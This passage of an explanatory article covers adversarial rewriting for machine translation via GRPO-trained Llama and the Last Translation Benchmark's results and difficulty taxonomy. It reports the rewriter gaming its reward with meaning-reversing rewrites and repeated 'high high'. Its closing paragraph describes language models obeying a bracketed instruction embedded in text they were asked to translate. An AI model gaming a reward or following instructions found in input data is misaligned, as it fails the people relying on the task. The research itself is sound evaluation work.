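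Some of the examples have no correct translation. One whole-word edit produced the meaningless sentence "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated *cable* into Czech as "telegram", which is a reasonable attempt. Such cases resemble the word-replacement attacks of 2018.

### Training a model to write difficult text

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to produce a difficult rewrite in a single attempt. They used reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each English sentence, the model writes several versions and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the versions with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. For a sentence x and its rewrite y, the total reward is

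r = 1.0 × r_td + 0.4 × r_len + 0.8 × r_sem + 0.5 × r_cola + 0.2 × r_lt

| Part | What it rewards | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| r_td | Worse translations | 5 × (QE(x) − QE(y)), kept between −2 and 2 |
| r_len | Similar length | Highest when the length is unchanged; −2 below half or above double |
| r_sem | Similar meaning | +0.5 if a similarity score is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| r_cola | Acceptable grammar | A classifier's judgment, from −1 to 1 |
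| r_lt | Few errors | 1 − 2 log(1 + e) for e errors found by a grammar checker, but at least −2 |

QE is the translation's COMET-Kiwi score. In one example, the model changed "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" into "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The average COMET score for the whole sentence fell from 0.59 to about 0.50, which gives an r_td of about 0.5.

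That rewrite roughly reverses the original, since selling luxury to ordinary people is not the same as mixing with them. The reward allows this because a rewrite that falls below the similarity threshold loses 0.8 points in total, which a further drop of 0.16 in COMET makes up for. Zogaj and colleagues included the similarity term mainly to stop the model from producing degenerate text.

On WMT's 2025 test set, translated into Italian, the rewrites lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48. Grammatical errors also fell, from 3.45 to 1.36 per text, so the model had not simply made the English worse. The cleaner grammar was mostly due to Llama itself, whose rewrites averaged 1.06 errors before any training. Those untrained rewrites were no harder to translate than the originals, with a COMET score of 0.64.

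Ten German speakers confirmed the main result on 50 of the texts, which NLLB had translated into German. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated translation quality at an average of 56.5 for the originals and 41.3 for the rewrites. Naturalness fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and grammar from 69.8 to 67.1. Relative to the drop in translation quality, these losses were much smaller than those from the two-phase gradient search.

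Zogaj and colleagues stopped training at step 2,000, before the reward had reached its maximum, because longer training made the model repetitive. At that point it favoured expressions such as "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", but each appeared fewer than 30 times in the rewritten test set. By step 3,500 it had learned to use one word that reliably lowered the score, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times.

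They also tried Sentinel as the reward. Sentinel rated the new texts as harder, but their translations scored 0.66 on COMET, slightly higher than those of the originals. Any method that relies on Sentinel alone, as the gradient search did, may therefore produce texts that are no harder to translate.

A more serious limitation is that both training and testing used NLLB and OPUS, which are much older than the leading language models. Idioms like "dead set" are common in the web text used to train large language models, so the rewrites may cause the leading systems much less trouble, but the results don't show whether they do.

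### The Last Translation Benchmark

In September 2026 Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released the Last Translation Benchmark, for which people wrote the difficult examples. Vilém Zouhar had co-written all four studies on web search and rewriting, but he and his new co-authors criticise such methods for often producing unnatural text. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, collected between May and 1 September 2026. About 95 per cent are text, averaging 20 words, and the rest include images, audio or video. Nearly three-quarters are translations into English.

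To submit an example, a contributor writes a source text and a correct translation. An online platform then shows how up to ten systems translate the source. The contributor looks for mistakes and writes one or more verification rules, each describing something a correct translation must get right. A language model checks every translation against every rule.

The platform accepts an example only if the contributor's own translation passes all the rules and at most two of the ten systems' translations do. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the systems' mistakes matter and that an expert translator could do better with the same information. Contributors with at least ten accepted examples became co-authors.

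The paper's first example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word *sestry*, which means female nurses. Under the verification rule, the translation should not use *sestra* or a similar word, because it implies that the nurses are women. A model that misses the clue when translating could easily miss it again when asked for a general rating, so the rule specifies which error to check for.

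Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 text examples, chosen partly for their difficulty. The table shows how many translations passed all their rules according to one verifier, the language model Qwen 3.7 Plus, and the average rating the same model gave when it had no rules. For some systems, 22 people also rated a sample of translations, first without the rules and then with them:

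| Translator | Passed all rules | Qwen's general rating | Human rating, no rules | Human rating, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 99.8% | 81.8 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 89.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15.0% | 82.8 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.0% | 85.0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.1% | 81.1 | – | – |
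| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 2.1% | 48.6 | – | – |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

These results are from September 2026, and developers have since released newer models. The human references score close to 100 per cent because an example could enter the benchmark only if its reference passed. The human ratings are better evidence that the references are good, since raters who had not seen the rules still preferred the references to Gemini's translations, though only by 4 points.

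Without rules, Qwen rated the translations of several systems above the human references. COMET-Kiwi did even worse, giving the human references a lower average score than each of the 29 systems. Zogaj and colleagues used COMET-Kiwi as their reward, so their human ratings are stronger evidence than the fall in COMET. The result also casts doubt on the other automatic searches, at least for text whose translation depends on slang or cultural knowledge.

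The choice of verifier made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate stayed between 37.3 and 43.7 per cent across six language models used as verifiers. Models were also less biased towards their own translations when verifying than when giving general ratings.

### How to read the pass rates

The benchmark excluded examples that most systems translated correctly, and contributors tried an average of ten translations before they had a valid example. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate of 41.9 per cent therefore does not mean that it gets most translations wrong. A system could translate 999 sentences out of 1,000 correctly and still score close to zero if people submitted only the one it got wrong.

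The acceptance rule keeps the scores low because at most two of the ten systems on the platform can pass each example, so the ten cannot average more than 20 per cent, however good they are. They averaged about 13 per cent in the final test. The other 19 systems also did badly, although contributors had never seen their translations, so the examples are not difficult only for the ten systems used to select them.

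The rule probably also exaggerates the lead of the best systems, because it keeps examples that only the best two can translate and excludes those that the best five can. Comparing Gemini with Google Translate is still informative because both were tested on the same examples, but the gap would be smaller on ordinary text.

To find out why the models failed, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues put the verification rules in the prompt. The language models' average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent, so they could usually translate correctly when told what to watch for. But some rules practically contain the answer, such as one saying to translate *babka* as a pastry, so the higher figure overstates the models' own translation ability.

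When the models wrote their own rules before translating, the pass rate reached only 13.0 per cent. To write a useful rule, they first had to identify the difficulty, which they had usually failed to do.

### What is difficult to translate in 2026

Two linguists examined part of the collection and worked out a taxonomy of the difficulties, which a language model then applied to all 3,456 examples. An example can have several labels. One set of labels records the level of language at which the difficulty arises:

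| Level | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic or lexical (the meaning of words) | 3,122 | 53% |
| Pragmatic (meaning that depends on context) | 1,385 | 23% |
| Morphological (parts of words) | 441 | 7% |
| Orthographic (spelling and writing systems) | 426 | 7% |
| Syntactic (sentence structure) | 393 | 7% |
| Phonological (sound) | 151 | 3% |

Spelling therefore accounts for at most 7 per cent of these labels. Many of the 426 cases are not misspellings, including a classical Telugu poem with archaic spelling and a Latin prophecy that is ambiguous because it lacks punctuation.

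A more detailed set of labels covers the causes. The most common are metaphors (1,082), cultural references (986) and words with several meanings (946). Slang has 453 labels and internet culture has 152, so some of the difficulties that Michel and Neubig found on Reddit in 2018 are still there. These are typical examples:

| Source | Difficulty | Typical mistake | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|
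| French *mon pain*, literally "my bread" | Slang for someone the speaker has a crush on | "my bread" | "my crush" |
| Japanese *inpurezonbi*, "impression zombies" | Internet term for spam accounts that chase views | Spanish for "impression zombies" | Spanish for "spam accounts that try to collect views" |
| Korean *halmeoni*, "grandmother", said by a shopkeeper | Polite way to address an older customer | "Grandma" | "Ma'am" |
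| Italian *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* | One word must stay in Italian | "How do you say cheese in English?" | "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" |

A few examples do resemble the noise in older tests, but reading the noisy text is only part of the task. In one, the system must translate "Thr r nl 4 lft" into German and leave out the vowels there too. DeepSeek V4 Pro managed it with "s snd nr nch 4 brg". Claude Haiku 4.5 understood the sentence but left in some vowels. Another example contains the Czech word *frnk*, which imitates the sound of something flying away. Gemma 4 took this correctly spelled word for a misspelled name and wrote "Frank".

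The small number of spelling problems is consistent with the finding that large models resist typos, but it is only weak evidence. Contributors chose what to submit, and the benchmark does not record attempts that failed to defeat enough systems. Misspellings could be rare because the systems handled them or because few people thought they were worth trying. The same caution applies to the other labels. Metaphors, for example, may be common partly because they are what people think of first when looking for a difficult sentence.

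Some translation difficulties come from the source text, while others arise only in particular language pairs. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues used a language model to adapt each of 100 examples to five new target languages. After automatic checks and human review, about 31 per cent of the adapted examples were still valid and difficult. Idioms and cultural references usually remained difficult, because a model that misinterprets a Hindi idiom will mistranslate it into both Czech and English. Problems with grammatical gender often disappeared, because languages such as Chinese and Persian do not have it.

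Language models can also mistake the text they are translating for an instruction, a weakness that older systems mostly lack. In one example, the text to be translated into French is "I hate trees!", preceded by a note in brackets stating that the target language should be Japanese. A correct translation would put both the note and the sentence into French. Most of the language models translated "I hate trees!" into Japanese and left out the note. Google Translate, which passed only 1.6 per cent of the examples in the main test, translated both parts into French.
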